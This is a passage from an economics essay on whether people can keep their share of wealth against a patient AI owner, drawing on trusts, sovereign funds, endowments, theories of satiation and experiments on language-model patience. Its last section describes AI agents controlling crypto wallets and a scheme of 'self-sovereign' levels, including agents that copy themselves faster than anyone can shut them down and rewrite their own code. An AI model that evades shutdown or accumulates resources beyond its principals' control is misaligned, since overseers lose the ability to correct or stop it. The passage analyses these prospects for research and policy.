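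Lawmakers have since loosened both limits. The 2009 Act lets new trusts in England and Wales last 125 years and reinvest their income throughout, though charities still face a 21-year limit on reinvestment unless a court or the charity regulator allows longer. South Dakota abolished its rule against perpetuities in 1983, and many other American states now allow trusts that last for centuries or for ever. The Scottish Law Commission notes that the states did this mainly to let families use a federal tax advantage. From 2026 each American can put $15 million into such a "dynasty trust", and if it is set up correctly, no federal estate tax is due when later heirs die. The trust avoids a tax that costs an ordinary rich family about 1.5% of its wealth a year. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach, who study trust law, estimated that about $100 billion had moved to states without the rule by 2003.

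Capital in a dynasty trust need not be divided or taxed at each death, which removes two of the disadvantages that human heirs have compared with an AI that never dies. Trammell and Patel expect families to invest more in such "commitment technology" as automation approaches, because heirs who spent a fortune could never earn it back. These trusts would help humanity keep its share of wealth, but the wealth in them would belong to a small number of families.

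A revived Thellusson Act might do little to restrain AI owners. The British limit on accumulation did not apply to trusts set up by companies, and companies can usually keep their profits indefinitely. Unless lawmakers extended the limit to companies, it would restrict human families but allow an AI to keep reinvesting capital held by a company.

### Perpetual owners before modern finance

The Church held about a quarter of the land in England in 1086, according to the Domesday survey. It never died or left a child heir, so landlords lost the payments they usually collected when a landholder did. Edward I therefore banned gifts of land to the Church in 1279, in the Statute of Mortmain (from the French for "dead hand"). The Crown later sold exemptions. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed more than 800 religious houses and took their property, and France's revolutionary government nationalised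 Church land in 1789.

In Muslim countries, a waqf is property whose owner has permanently dedicated its income to a purpose, such as running a school or supporting the owner's descendants. The economist Timur Kuran cites estimates that waqfs held a third of Tunisia's farmland in 1883 and an eighth of Egypt's in 1949. Their religious status gave them some protection from rulers, but it also made the founder's instructions very hard to change. Kuran argues that this kept much property in uses that no longer made sense. Egypt abolished family waqfs in 1952 and soon put the charitable ones under state control.

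These owners grew mostly through gifts rather than reinvestment, since they spent most of their income on monks, mosques and the poor. They are therefore better evidence of how long an owner can keep capital than of compounding. They kept theirs for centuries, then lost much of it to governments that needed money and could see where it was.

### Norway and Alaska

A government can spend a fund it owns without having to confiscate it. Norway and Alaska both saved part of their oil income in such funds, and they limit this spending in different ways.

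Norway's fund was worth just under 21,300 billion kroner at the end of 2025, according to the Norwegian Government's *Annual white paper on the Government Pension Fund* (2026). A guideline ties spending to the fund's expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3%. The figure was 4% until 2017, and every party in parliament except the Progress Party supported the cut, according to *The budgetary rule*. In May 2026 ministers planned to spend 2.7% of the fund that year. They proposed the same percentage for 2027, or 608.4 billion kroner, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

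Norwegian governments can spend more without breaking the 3% guideline whenever the fund grows. The fund earned almost 2,400 billion kroner in 2025, and 3% of that is another 72 billion a year. The government showed some sign of restraint in its revised budget for 2026, when it proposed 10 billion kroner more for electricity support but 4.9 billion less in total withdrawals than the adopted budget had allowed.

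A bad decade would be a harder test, because the fund now pays for about 27% of the central government's budget. If the fund lost 30% of its value, a withdrawal as large as 2026's would be 3.9% of what remained. The government would have to raise taxes, cut spending or withdraw more than 3%. The guideline allows larger withdrawals in downturns, which is why withdrawals in normal years should be well below 3%.

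Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which gives voters a personal reason to defend the fund.

Alaskans have had less reason to defend reinvestment. In 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that lawmakers could set the amount each year despite an older formula. A 2018 law limits total annual withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022, including a payment for energy costs, but $1,000 in 2025. Legislators argue every year, so far mostly over how to divide the withdrawals between dividends and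 public services, but both sides would gain in the short run from larger withdrawals.

### Universities and foundations

The economist James Tobin set out the usual principle for university endowments in 1974. He called trustees "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present" and thought they should treat all generations equally. Under his principle, a university should spend only an amount it could sustain forever, adjusted for inflation, without counting on new gifts. With $1 billion and a 5% real return, it could spend $50 million a year in today's money.

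Tobin's principle preserves the amount each generation receives but not the endowment's share of wealth. An endowment that spends its whole real return does not grow in real terms, while the economy continues to grow. A university that wanted to keep its share would have to reinvest more or find new donors.

Each year, most American universities spend between 4% and 5% of their endowment's average value over several years. Jeffrey Brown and co-authors found in 2014 that universities tended to cut payouts after market losses by more than their spending rules required. The researchers called this hoarding, because it hurt current students and staff just when money was short.

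In 2017 Congress introduced a 1.4% tax on the investment income of the richest private universities, and in 2025 it raised the top rate to 8%. From 2026 the top rate applies to universities with more than $2 million in endowment assets per student and at least 3,000 fee-paying students. If an endowment earns 7% a year before inflation and all of it is taxable, an 8% tax costs it 0.56% of its value each year, up from about 0.1% under the old rate. After a century, the endowment would be more than a third smaller than under the old rate.

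American private foundations must also pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, a minimum that dates from a 1969 tax law. Trammell and Patel point out that foundations can largely get round this rule. They also think it would matter little in an automated economy, where returns may be many times higher than 5%. A foundation earning 50% a year could pay out 5% and still grow by 45%. But it would fall far behind an owner that started with the same wealth, earned the same return and paid out nothing. After a century, the foundation would have only about 3% as much as that owner.

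### Patient philanthropy

In a 2020 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Trammell argued that donors who care about future people as much as present ones should consider investing their money for a long time before giving it away. Most other donors and governments are impatient, so they already spend a lot on present needs. A patient donor can leave those needs to them and let the money grow. Later donors may also know more about how to do good.

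Waiting helps more people only if the money grows faster than the cost of helping. Suppose saving a life costs $5,000 today, the cost rises by 3% a year, and investments return 5%, both after inflation. After a century, the $5,000 will have grown to about $657,000 and saving a life will cost about $96,000, so the money will save almost seven people instead of one. But if the fund also has a 2% chance of being lost each year, it has only a 13% chance of lasting the century, and the expected number of people saved falls to about 0.9, slightly fewer than if the money were spent today.

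Donors have several reasons to expect losses:

- **Expropriation.** A government may tax or seize the money, as happened to the monasteries. Donors can spread their money over several countries, though a fund large enough to matter would still be easy to notice.
- **Drift.** Later managers may use the money for something the founder would not have wanted. Henry Ford II resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that its staff didn't appreciate the capitalism that had paid for it.
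- **Mismanagement.** Trustees may invest badly or spend the money on lawyers, as in Thellusson's case. Customers can leave a badly run business, but the beneficiaries of a 200-year fund are mostly not born yet.

Some of these objections matter less if the aim is only to preserve humanity's share of wealth. Drift from the original purpose matters a great deal to a founder, but a fund that has moved from training apprentices to promoting tourism still belongs to people. Mismanagement reduces the human share directly, while expropriation reduces it only if the government then spends the money or an unaligned AI gets hold of it.

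A large enough patient fund could save on behalf of people who don't want to save. If people put a tenth of their wealth into funds that reinvested everything forever, humanity would keep most of its share of wealth, as in the earlier example of an earmarked endowment. But philanthropists control far less than a tenth of the world's wealth, and most of them want to see the results of their giving.

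### Public funds for AI wealth

Several governments and companies took up the idea of public ownership of AI wealth in 2025 and 2026, but they mostly produced proposals. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. That August his government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants already promised to Intel. The government holds the shares itself and pays citizens no dividend from them. Anthropic's October 2025 list of policy ideas included national funds with stakes in AI, and OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund for all Americans in April 2026.

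*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed design. Firms that receive large public research grants, government contracts or publicly funded computing power would give 1% to 5% of their shares to a public fund. The fund would also receive part of the revenue from a new tax on the value that AI and robots add, with lower rates for firms that retrain workers or create new jobs. It would pay every citizen a dividend and finance education, public services and insurance for displaced workers. Syed and colleagues cite Alaska as a precedent for the dividend, but have not yet tested their scheme on a real economy.

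The shares alone would not amount to much. If firms with 40% of a country's capital each gave up 5% of their shares, the fund would own 2% of that capital. The tax could make the fund larger over time. But in their equations, the fund's growth also depends on how much it distributes each year, which they don't specify. If the fund paid out its whole return, it would grow only when it received new shares or tax revenue.

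Such a fund would give people who own no shares some income from automation, which is what most of its supporters want. But it would protect humanity's share of wealth in the long run only if it reinvested much more than existing public funds do.

### How much ground does a 4% payout lose?

Suppose a public fund and an AI each start with $100 and earn 5% a year after inflation. The fund pays out 4% of its value each year, so it grows by 1% a year. The AI pays out nothing and grows by 5%. After a century, the fund has $270 and the AI has about $13,150. The ratio of the fund's wealth to the AI's halves every 18 years and ends the century at 2%.

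The table shows the same calculation for other payouts. The last column assumes that people hold all their wealth in such funds, spend everything the funds pay them and start with 99 times as much as the AI.

| Yearly payout | Fund's value after 100 years | Relative to an owner that pays out nothing | Years from 99:1 to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $13,150 | 100% | never |
| 1% | $5,050 | 38% | 480 |
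| 3%, Norway's guideline | $725 | 5.5% | 159 |
| 4% | $270 | 2.1% | 118 |
| 5%, Alaska's limit | $100 | 0.8% | 94 |

Management fees slow a fund's growth just as payouts do. A fund that pays out 3% a year and charges 1% grows as slowly as one that pays out 4% and charges nothing. Norway's fund costs only about 0.04% a year to run, but many private funds cost more than 1%.

To keep at least half of its relative position for a century, a fund with a 5% return could pay out only about 0.7% a year. At first, people would receive less than a fifth of what a 4% payout would give them. The fund would grow faster under the lower payout, but its yearly payments would take about 54 years to catch up, so most of the adults who agreed to the rule would be worse off.

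Payouts reduce the human share of wealth only if people spend them. If people saved a quarter of a 4% payout and earned the same 5% on it, they would at first spend about 3% of their total wealth a year, the rate in Norway's guideline. If they kept spending at that rate, parity would come after 159 years instead of 118.

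## Would people living in abundance reinvest nearly everything?

People might reinvest nearly everything, even without a fund to restrain them, if their wants are satiable, meaning that beyond some level of consumption there is nothing more they want to buy. A family that wants $100,000 a year and has $2 million invested at 5% spends its whole return. If its wealth grows a thousandfold and its wants stay the same, it spends a thousandth of the return and reinvests the rest without giving anything up. Such fixed spending reduces people's share of wealth once, and the loss doesn't compound.

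The evidence for this hopeful argument is mixed. Very rich people leave most of their income unspent, but whole countries have raised their consumption almost as fast as their incomes.

### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the best-known forecast that people's wants would be largely satisfied, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but he expected people to come close to meeting their absolute needs within that century if they avoided major wars and large population growth. He expected them then to work about fifteen hours a week.

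Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared this forecast with what happened in Britain. By 2011 output per person was just over five times its 1931 level, so Keynes was right about growth. But men's average working year had fallen only from 2,500 hours to 1,840, compared with the 780 hours that a fifteen-hour week would have meant.

Consumption per person rose 4.7-fold over the same eighty years. If it had grown only with the square root of output, it would have risen 2.3-fold. Consumption lagged well behind output until about 1971 and then grew faster, rising 2.5-fold by 2011 while output doubled. The early lag doesn't prove people were saving more, because output also includes government spending.

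Crafts points out that people took much of their extra leisure at the end of their lives. A 20-year-old man could expect under five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. The longer retirement required more savings, which gave men a reason to keep working long hours. These savings add to human wealth while people hold them, but most savers intend to spend them in old age.

Even if Keynes had been right about wants, people might not have kept their share of wealth. He expected people who had enough to lose interest in accumulating more, and to regard the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Only a minority would still "blindly pursue wealth", and if a thrifty AI were also accumulating it, preserving humanity's share would depend on that minority.

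### Why the very rich keep saving

Some people already have more than they could easily consume. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, gives the example of Bill Gates, then worth about $40 billion. At a 10% return, Gates would have had to spend over $10 million a day on things that don't last to stop getting richer. H. L. Hunt, when he was the richest man in the world, said that for practical purposes someone with $200,000 a year was as well off as he was.

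Carroll compared the usual explanations for saving with surveys of American households from 1983 to 1995. People who save only for their own old age should run down their wealth after they retire, but the richest 1% showed no sign of doing so. They also had far more wealth than a standard model predicted, even when the model assumed a discount rate of zero. Only 4% of rich households in the 1992 survey named leaving an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving. Hardly any rich old people without children said they spent more than their income, although the surveys included few such people. Dynan and colleagues gave inheritance more weight as a reason for saving.

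Carroll concluded that the rich value wealth itself, or something that comes with it, such as status, power or the ability to give. In his model, the curvature (γ) is 2 for consumption and 1 for wealth, so the appeal of more consumption fades faster than the appeal of more wealth. People with little wealth spend all of it during their lives. Above a threshold, lifetime spending grows roughly with the square root of wealth, so somebody with 100 times the threshold spends about 10% of their wealth, and somebody with 10,000 times the threshold spends about 1%. In the earlier example of people who love wealth, the appeal of wealth and consumption faded at the same rate, so they kept spending a fixed fraction.

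Carroll argues that greed, ambition and generosity all lead to much the same saving. Over centuries, though, these motives could affect humanity's share of wealth differently. People who save to give may pass their money to others who spend it. People who save to outrank their neighbours can save less if their neighbours do. But someone who wants power over the distant future has a reason to keep up with AIs too.

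The 400 richest Americans gave 0.6% of their wealth a year to charity from 2018 to 2020, according to *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025). If humanity spent only that share of its wealth each year and an AI spent nothing, the AI would need about 770 years to go from 1% of all wealth to half. The top 400 also paid 24% of their income in tax, or roughly 1.3% of their wealth a year. If governments spent all of that tax on consumption, the time would fall to about 240 years, and counting what the rich spent on themselves would shorten it further.

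Fortunes at the very top have nevertheless grown fast. Saez and Zucman (2026) calculate that the wealth of roughly the 400 richest Americans grew by 6.5% a year after inflation from 1982 to 2025, about five percentage points faster than average family income. Boll, Saez and Zucman report in *California Billionaires* that the real wealth of the state's billionaire class grew 38-fold from 1982 to 2026, while average family income about doubled. These figures track whoever was richest at the time, not the same families throughout, so they include new founders who replaced older fortunes. They also include the rise in share prices during the AI boom. For both reasons, they are weak evidence about how much the rich save.

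### What other people want, and what they do with windfalls

Most people say they want much less than a billionaire's fortune. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would need for their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion. Fewer than a quarter chose the maximum, and most chose $10 million or less, as one of the researchers reports in Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*

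Bain also re-examined American surveys from 1975 to 1991, which the economist Richard Easterlin had used to argue that people's wants grow as fast as their incomes. When Bain included all respondents, richer people had fewer unmet wants from a list of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, and many had none. Reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything people might want. Bain replied that only about half the respondents said they wanted a lot of money, which could have bought them anything.

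People probably based these answers on the goods that exist now and on how their neighbours live now. Someone estimating the cost of an ideal life in 1930 would not have included a smartphone. The surveys also don't show what people would do with more money than their ideal life requires. They could keep it invested, give it to relatives who would spend it, or not bother to earn it.

Lottery winners provide some evidence of how people use unexpected money. Fagereng, Holm and Natvik (2021) found in *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets* that Norwegian winners' spending peaked in the year of the win and returned to normal within five years. They estimate that even winners with plenty of ready savings and large prizes, between $8,300 and $150,000, spent slightly under half of the money in the first year. In an earlier version of the paper, the quarter of winners with the smallest prizes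 spent twice as large a fraction of their prize as the quarter with the largest.

Winners spend a smaller fraction of larger prizes, as we would expect if wants are satiable. But spending half in one year is far from reinvesting nearly everything, and even the largest of these prizes would have changed most winners' lives less than a thousandfold rise in wealth would.

### When satiation reduces saving

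People whose wants fade quickly may save less, because an extra dollar will mean little to them once they are richer. The table applies the formula for the best spending plan to four people who care only about their own consumption, live on capital that returns 5%, and have a discount rate (ρ) of 1%. The last column shows how long an AI that spends nothing would take to go from 1% of all wealth to half if everyone else behaved like that person.

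| Curvature (γ) | Spending grows each year by | Spending rate | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 460 |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 153 |
| 4 | 1% | 4% | 115 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% | 100 |

The person with a γ of 10 has wants that are closest to satiable and loses share fastest. This person spends 4.6% of their wealth however rich they get, because a slowly rising standard of living gives them no reason to accumulate faster.

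The hopeful argument assumes instead that people become so rich that more consumption is worthless to them both now and later, so they have no reason to spend sooner. But people who want nothing more have no reason to save either. They will keep the surplus only out of habit, or because they care about something besides their own consumption, as the rich do in Carroll's account.

*Secular Satiation* (Saint-Paul, 2017) models an economy in which people can have enough of every existing good but firms can invent new ones. The same economy could end up in either of two states, depending on what people expect. If they expect many new goods, they save more to buy them, which lowers interest rates and makes it cheaper for firms to develop the goods. If they expect few new goods, they save less, and the economy can settle into a state with less capital and less variety in which everybody has enough.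 In a version where people choose their working hours, Saint-Paul calls these outcomes a "consumer society" and a "leisure society".

A leisure society would leave more of the future capital stock to any AI that still wanted to accumulate. Saint-Paul also found that when people differ in patience, the more patient can end up with all they want and the rest with almost no wealth, much as Ramsey had predicted.

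### What could absorb the wealth

New goods may keep people from ever having enough. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. After a while, more horses would add almost nothing to anyone's life, and no number of them could make up for the lack of modern medicine. In his model, the value of an extra dollar depends on how much people spend per product. If their spending and the range of products both double, an extra dollar is worth as much as before. The best plan then becomes:

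growth of consumption = growth in the range of products + (r − ρ)/γ

If the range of products grows by 1% a year, the person with a γ of 2 in the table spends 2% of their wealth each year instead of 3%, so parity comes after 230 years instead of 153. New goods make people save more, because there will be better things to buy later. But they also keep consumption from becoming a negligible share of income. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that models without new products overstate how much growth will turn people away from consumption.

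Status goods could absorb any amount of money, since the price of outbidding everyone else rises with everyone's income. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Astral Codex Ten suggests that land on Earth and objects made before advanced AI could also become prestige goods. But if one person buys a beach from another, the money stays in human hands. Carroll notes that many of the luxuries we associate with the rich, such as art, estates and sports teams, are assets of this kind.

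Rivalry over status therefore reduces humanity's share of wealth only if people use up resources on it, pay AIs for it, or hold beaches instead of productive capital. If a beach gains 3% a year in value while capital returns 5%, its owner in effect spends the 2% difference on enjoying the beach.

Population growth is a more serious drain, because total spending rises even if each person's wants stay fixed. In the earlier case, where people start with 99 units, earn a 5% return and spend a fixed 2.97 units a year, the AI ends up with 2.5% of all wealth. If the population grows by 1% a year and spending per person stays the same, the AI ends up with 3.9%. At 2% population growth, the human share falls towards zero.

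Population could grow much faster than that. Astral Codex Ten points out that with artificial wombs and robot nannies, a rich person could pay to have thousands or even millions of children. If people could also live as software, they might multiply as fast as they could buy computers. The effect of longer lives is less certain. They add years of spending, but people who expect to live for centuries have more reason to save and no deadline for spending the money.

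Some people may want to help others without limit. Keynes thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after one's own needs were met. For a donor who wants to help as many people as possible, helping the millionth person matters as much as helping the first. Such a donor reduces the human share of wealth by feeding people today, but saves just as a patient AI does when investing to feed more people later.

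### Two spending rules compared

Suppose again that people own 99 units, an AI that spends nothing owns 1, and capital returns 5%. People first spend 3% of their wealth a year. After that, their spending grows either in proportion to their wealth or with its square root. In the second case, they spend ten times as much when they are a hundred times richer.

| Years | Human share, square root | Human share, proportional | Spending compared with start, square root | Spending compared with start, proportional |
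|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 83% | 5.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 200 | 94% | 20% | 60 times | 55 times |
| 300 | 94% | 1% | 724 times | 403 times |

The human share levels off at 94% under the square-root rule and goes to zero under the proportional rule. People who follow the square-root rule consume less at first than those who follow the proportional rule, but after about 180 years they have so much more capital that they consume more.

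Their long-run position depends on the consumed share of capital income (c) at the start:

long-run odds = starting odds × (1 − c)²

In this example c is 60%, so the odds fall from 99 to about 16. The formula has a square because the square root of their wealth behaves like a fund that pays out a fixed sum each year. That fund loses a fraction c of its position once, so their wealth falls to (1 − c)² of what it would otherwise have been.

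Spending that grows only slightly more slowly than wealth protects the human share much less. The next table shows the long-run human share for rules between the two extremes, again with spending starting at 3% of wealth.

| A tenfold rise in wealth multiplies spending by | Human share at a 5% return | Human share at a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed spending) | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| 3.2 (square root) | 94% | 98% |
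| 6.3 | 50% | 94% |
| 7.9 | 1% | 74% |
| 10 (proportional) | 0% | 0% |

British consumption grew almost as fast as output from 1931 to 2011, so a tenfold rise in output would have multiplied consumption by almost nine. If people's spending rose with wealth in the same way, they would end up with about 18% of all wealth at a 10% return and almost none at 5%. Output is a rough stand-in for wealth, and eighty years of moderate growth may be a poor guide to a world thousands of times richer. Still, no country has yet shown the restraint that the square-root rule requires, though some of the richest individuals may have.

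### Who would do the saving?

A thousandfold rise in the value of capital does nothing for people who own none. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. The human share of wealth therefore depends mostly on what rich owners do, and could hold up even if everyone else spent all they had.

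Suppose a few rich people own half of the 99 units and reinvest everything, while everyone else spends 3% of their wealth a year. The human share never falls below 98%. But the savers own 95% of human wealth after a century and 99.8% after two. At a 5% return, everyone else still gets 2% richer each year while their share shrinks, just as humanity's would relative to a thrifty AI.

The division might be between generations as well as classes. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which everybody receives $50,000 a year from the government and investments briefly grow a thousandfold each year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while someone who spends it all has only the next payment. People born after returns fall would never get the same chance.

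Sharing wealth more widely could conflict with preserving humanity's share of it. If a government took 2% of the savers' wealth each year and gave it to people who spent it, the savers' wealth would shrink by 2% a year relative to an untaxed AI's. A payment that never rose would cost the savers much less, because it would soon be a tiny part of their fortunes, but the people who lived on it would gain nothing from further growth.

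## Would unaligned AIs own wealth, and would they save more than people?

AIs can't legally own anything today, but some already control money, and companies may have business reasons to let them control more. Whether AIs would save more than people is much less certain. In experiments, language models often choose to wait for a larger reward, but they have no use for the money, so their choices are weak evidence of how an AI owner would behave. AIs could also increase their share of wealth without saving more than people, by earning higher returns or by taking people's property.

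### What the law allows and what AI agents can already do

Legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026). An AI therefore can't hold property in its own name, and people it harms have to sue whoever built or deployed it. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit against a chatbot's developers go ahead over a teenager's suicide.

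But an AI can control money without legally owning it. A bank has to know who its customers are, while a cryptocurrency wallet works for any person or program that has its secret key. Some companies already accept cryptocurrency as payment for cloud computing and language model use, and new payment systems such as Google's AP2 are meant to let software make purchases by itself. A court might rule that the money in an AI's wallet belongs to the AI's developer, but nobody could move it without the key.

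A few AI agents have earned money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet, became a millionaire in cryptocurrency, according to a 2025 BBC headline. Another agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Agents can also hire people to do physical work through the website RentAHuman.

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI that pays for its own operation and needs no continuing human involvement. They describe four levels on the way there:

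- **Level 1.** A human sponsor pays for everything and can stop the agent by cancelling its accounts.
- **Level 2.** The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but the company that hosts it can still shut it down.
- **Level 3.** The agent rents other computers and starts new copies of itself faster than anyone can shut them down.
- **Level 4.** The agent also rewrites its own code and changes its strategy when conditions change.

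In April 2026 they saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. When the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, came out in late 2025, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so they could probably earn much more now. Most agents with wallets have depended on a single source of income, usually selling novelty currencies called meme coins.

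An AI agent that covers its costs may still save little, because it has to pay for computing much as people pay for food and rent. If an agent earns $1.10 an hour and pays $1 for computing, it can save at most 9% of its income, while the top fifth of American households by income saved 24% in the 1980s. Competition could keep the agent's margin thin, because anyone who can run the same model can offer the same service. The AI in the earlier examples, which spends nothing, is therefore more like an investor with a large fortune than a freelancer.

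The developer may also take part of the profit. Qu and colleagues describe one design in which each copy of an agent has a private wallet and passes some of its surplus to a second wallet it shares with the developer. They expect designs that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones. If such an agent earned 20% a year on its capital and passed on a quarter of that, its capital would grow by 15% a year, and the other 5% would add to human wealth.

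Lawmakers could give AIs a limited legal identity so that courts could fine an AI, freeze its funds or require it to carry insurance. Qu and colleagues warn that developers might use this to escape liability, and propose that anyone who enables or profits from the AI remain responsible as well. *Consider granting AIs freedom* goes further and discusses giving AIs the right to own themselves and make contracts, much as Salib and Goldstein propose.

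In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AIs will find it very difficult to do business if lawmakers don't let them own property. If lawmakers do, he expects AIs to end up with all the capital, even if nobody ever takes anything from a human. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts, but not AIs, as owners whose wealth might keep growing.

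### The dual economy of people and AIs

Growiec and colleagues consider what happens after "transformative AI" arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Until then, they assume, human-owned AI companies collect the income from AI services. Later, an AI might control that income itself. Managers or lawmakers might give it the authority, perhaps by making it a legal person. Alternatively, a person might own the assets on paper for it, or the AI might operate illegally.

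An AI's control over wealth would be more secure in some of these cases than in others. If it ran a company for human shareholders, they would still own the company, so the human share of wealth would not officially fall, though the AI might decide how much profit to reinvest. A person who held money on the AI's behalf could keep it, since they would be its legal owner. Governments could seize any illegal holdings they found. Only legal personhood would let an AI build up a fortune openly, and governments could then tax that fortune.

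If AIs acquire capital and respect human property, Growiec and colleagues expect the dual economy described earlier, in which the human part becomes negligible. This result doesn't depend on AIs being more patient than people. In the model, machines are useful only if a human or an AI does the thinking needed to run them. The human part of the economy relies on human thinking, perhaps helped by simple AI tools, and the supply of that thinking grows slowly. If people built more machines than they could run, the extra ones would add little.

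Suppose the human economy can grow by only 2% a year because of this, while the AI economy grows by 20%. A 99-to-1 human lead in wealth would then disappear in about 28 years. People could not prevent this by saving more, because they would have nothing productive to invest in. They would also miss out on the faster growth, unlike people in most of the earlier examples, who become very rich as their share falls. Growiec and colleagues add that wealth might be fairly equal among people in such an economy.

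The forecast depends on people staying out of the AI economy. If they could buy shares in factories run by AIs, they would earn the same returns on capital as AIs, and those who reinvested everything could grow their wealth as fast. Once fees for AI work had become negligible, shares of wealth would again depend on saving rates and returns.

### What experiments show about patience

Researchers have begun giving language models the patience tests that psychologists give people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that models discounted later rewards three to eight times less steeply than people do. In the standard formula for this test, a reward that arrives in D days is worth its amount divided by 1 + kD, where k measures impatience. People have a k of about 0.013, so $100 in a month is worth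 about $72 to them today, compared with $88 to $95 for the models.

Even so, these answers imply far too much impatience for an investor. If we extend the formula to a year, the most patient figure in that range makes $100 a year from now worth only $63 today. An owner that impatient would want a return of almost 60% a year before saving anything. As with the Danish experiment on patience and wealth, the numbers are useful for ranking but can't serve as discount rates (ρ) in the economic models.

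The models' answers also changed easily. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made one small model less patient and a slightly larger one more patient. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and said the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

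The researchers also changed Qwen3-4B's patience directly. Adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity multiplied its odds of preferring a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger versions of the pattern made its writing worse. If developers can adjust patience this way, a model need not keep the patience it has after training.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They then told the models to focus on the present or the future. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, changed their answers as much as one would expect. These two also became less patient when told to imagine a national disaster and more patient when told to act as a finance minister. Some of the other models gave the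 same answer every time, and some answered almost at random.

When Mazyaki and colleagues told the same two models to act as an AI, both favoured later rewards. The researchers concluded that the models see themselves as future-oriented. But people often describe AIs as far-sighted, so the models may only have been playing a role, as they did with the finance minister.

A different kind of test infers patience from behaviour. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had models play an unemployed worker who receives one job offer at a time and must take it or wait for another. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage. The models' choices were hard to reconcile with any consistent set of preferences, and more fragile than their choices in simple games about sharing money. The models' written reasoning also showed that they sometimes recognised a famous experiment and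 drew on what economists had written about it. In those cases, their answers may not reflect their own preferences at all.

More advanced models may be less patient than the small ones. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences as they become larger and more advanced. If this also holds for choices over time, the gap in patience between models and people would shrink.

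Even consistent answers might not reflect goals that a model would act on. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* asked seven models which outcomes they preferred, then promised those outcomes as prizes for good writing. In one case, a sponsor would save 60 giant pandas if the model's essay won a competition. No model wrote reliably better for outcomes it had said it preferred, and even a promise to save 1,000 human lives made no difference. The models did write better when told to try harder, and somewhat worse when the prize was harmful, such as research on bioweapons. The experiment did not cover patience, but a model that won't work harder for outcomes it says it prefers may not save for them either.

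These tests are better evidence about AI as an adviser, which could change how much people save. They are much weaker evidence about AI as an owner, partly because none of them measures curvature (γ). Waiting four weeks for an extra cent doesn't show whether an AI would value its billionth dollar as much as its first, and in a fast-growing economy that could matter more than impatience. Researchers could learn more by letting agents keep real money for months and watching how they use it. Qu and colleagues note that there are still no good tests that measure both what an agent earns and what it spends.

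### Reasons to expect patience, and reasons to doubt it

An AI can save over a longer period than a person because it can move to new hardware indefinitely, while a 70-year-old woman who saves only for herself has perhaps 20 years left to enjoy the money. AI researcher Beren Millidge said in a December 2025 talk that AIs are immortal and so have long time horizons. An AI whose goal has no natural limit or deadline, such as making paperclips, can also put off spending for as long as its capital keeps growing.

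A developer could also tell an AI to save. Qu and colleagues assume that self-sovereign agents will have goals their developers choose, such as surviving a long time or continuing to earn revenue. An agent with that instruction might keep reinvesting after its developer died or lost interest. It would then be a patient owner whose savings benefit nobody, even though it never developed goals of its own.

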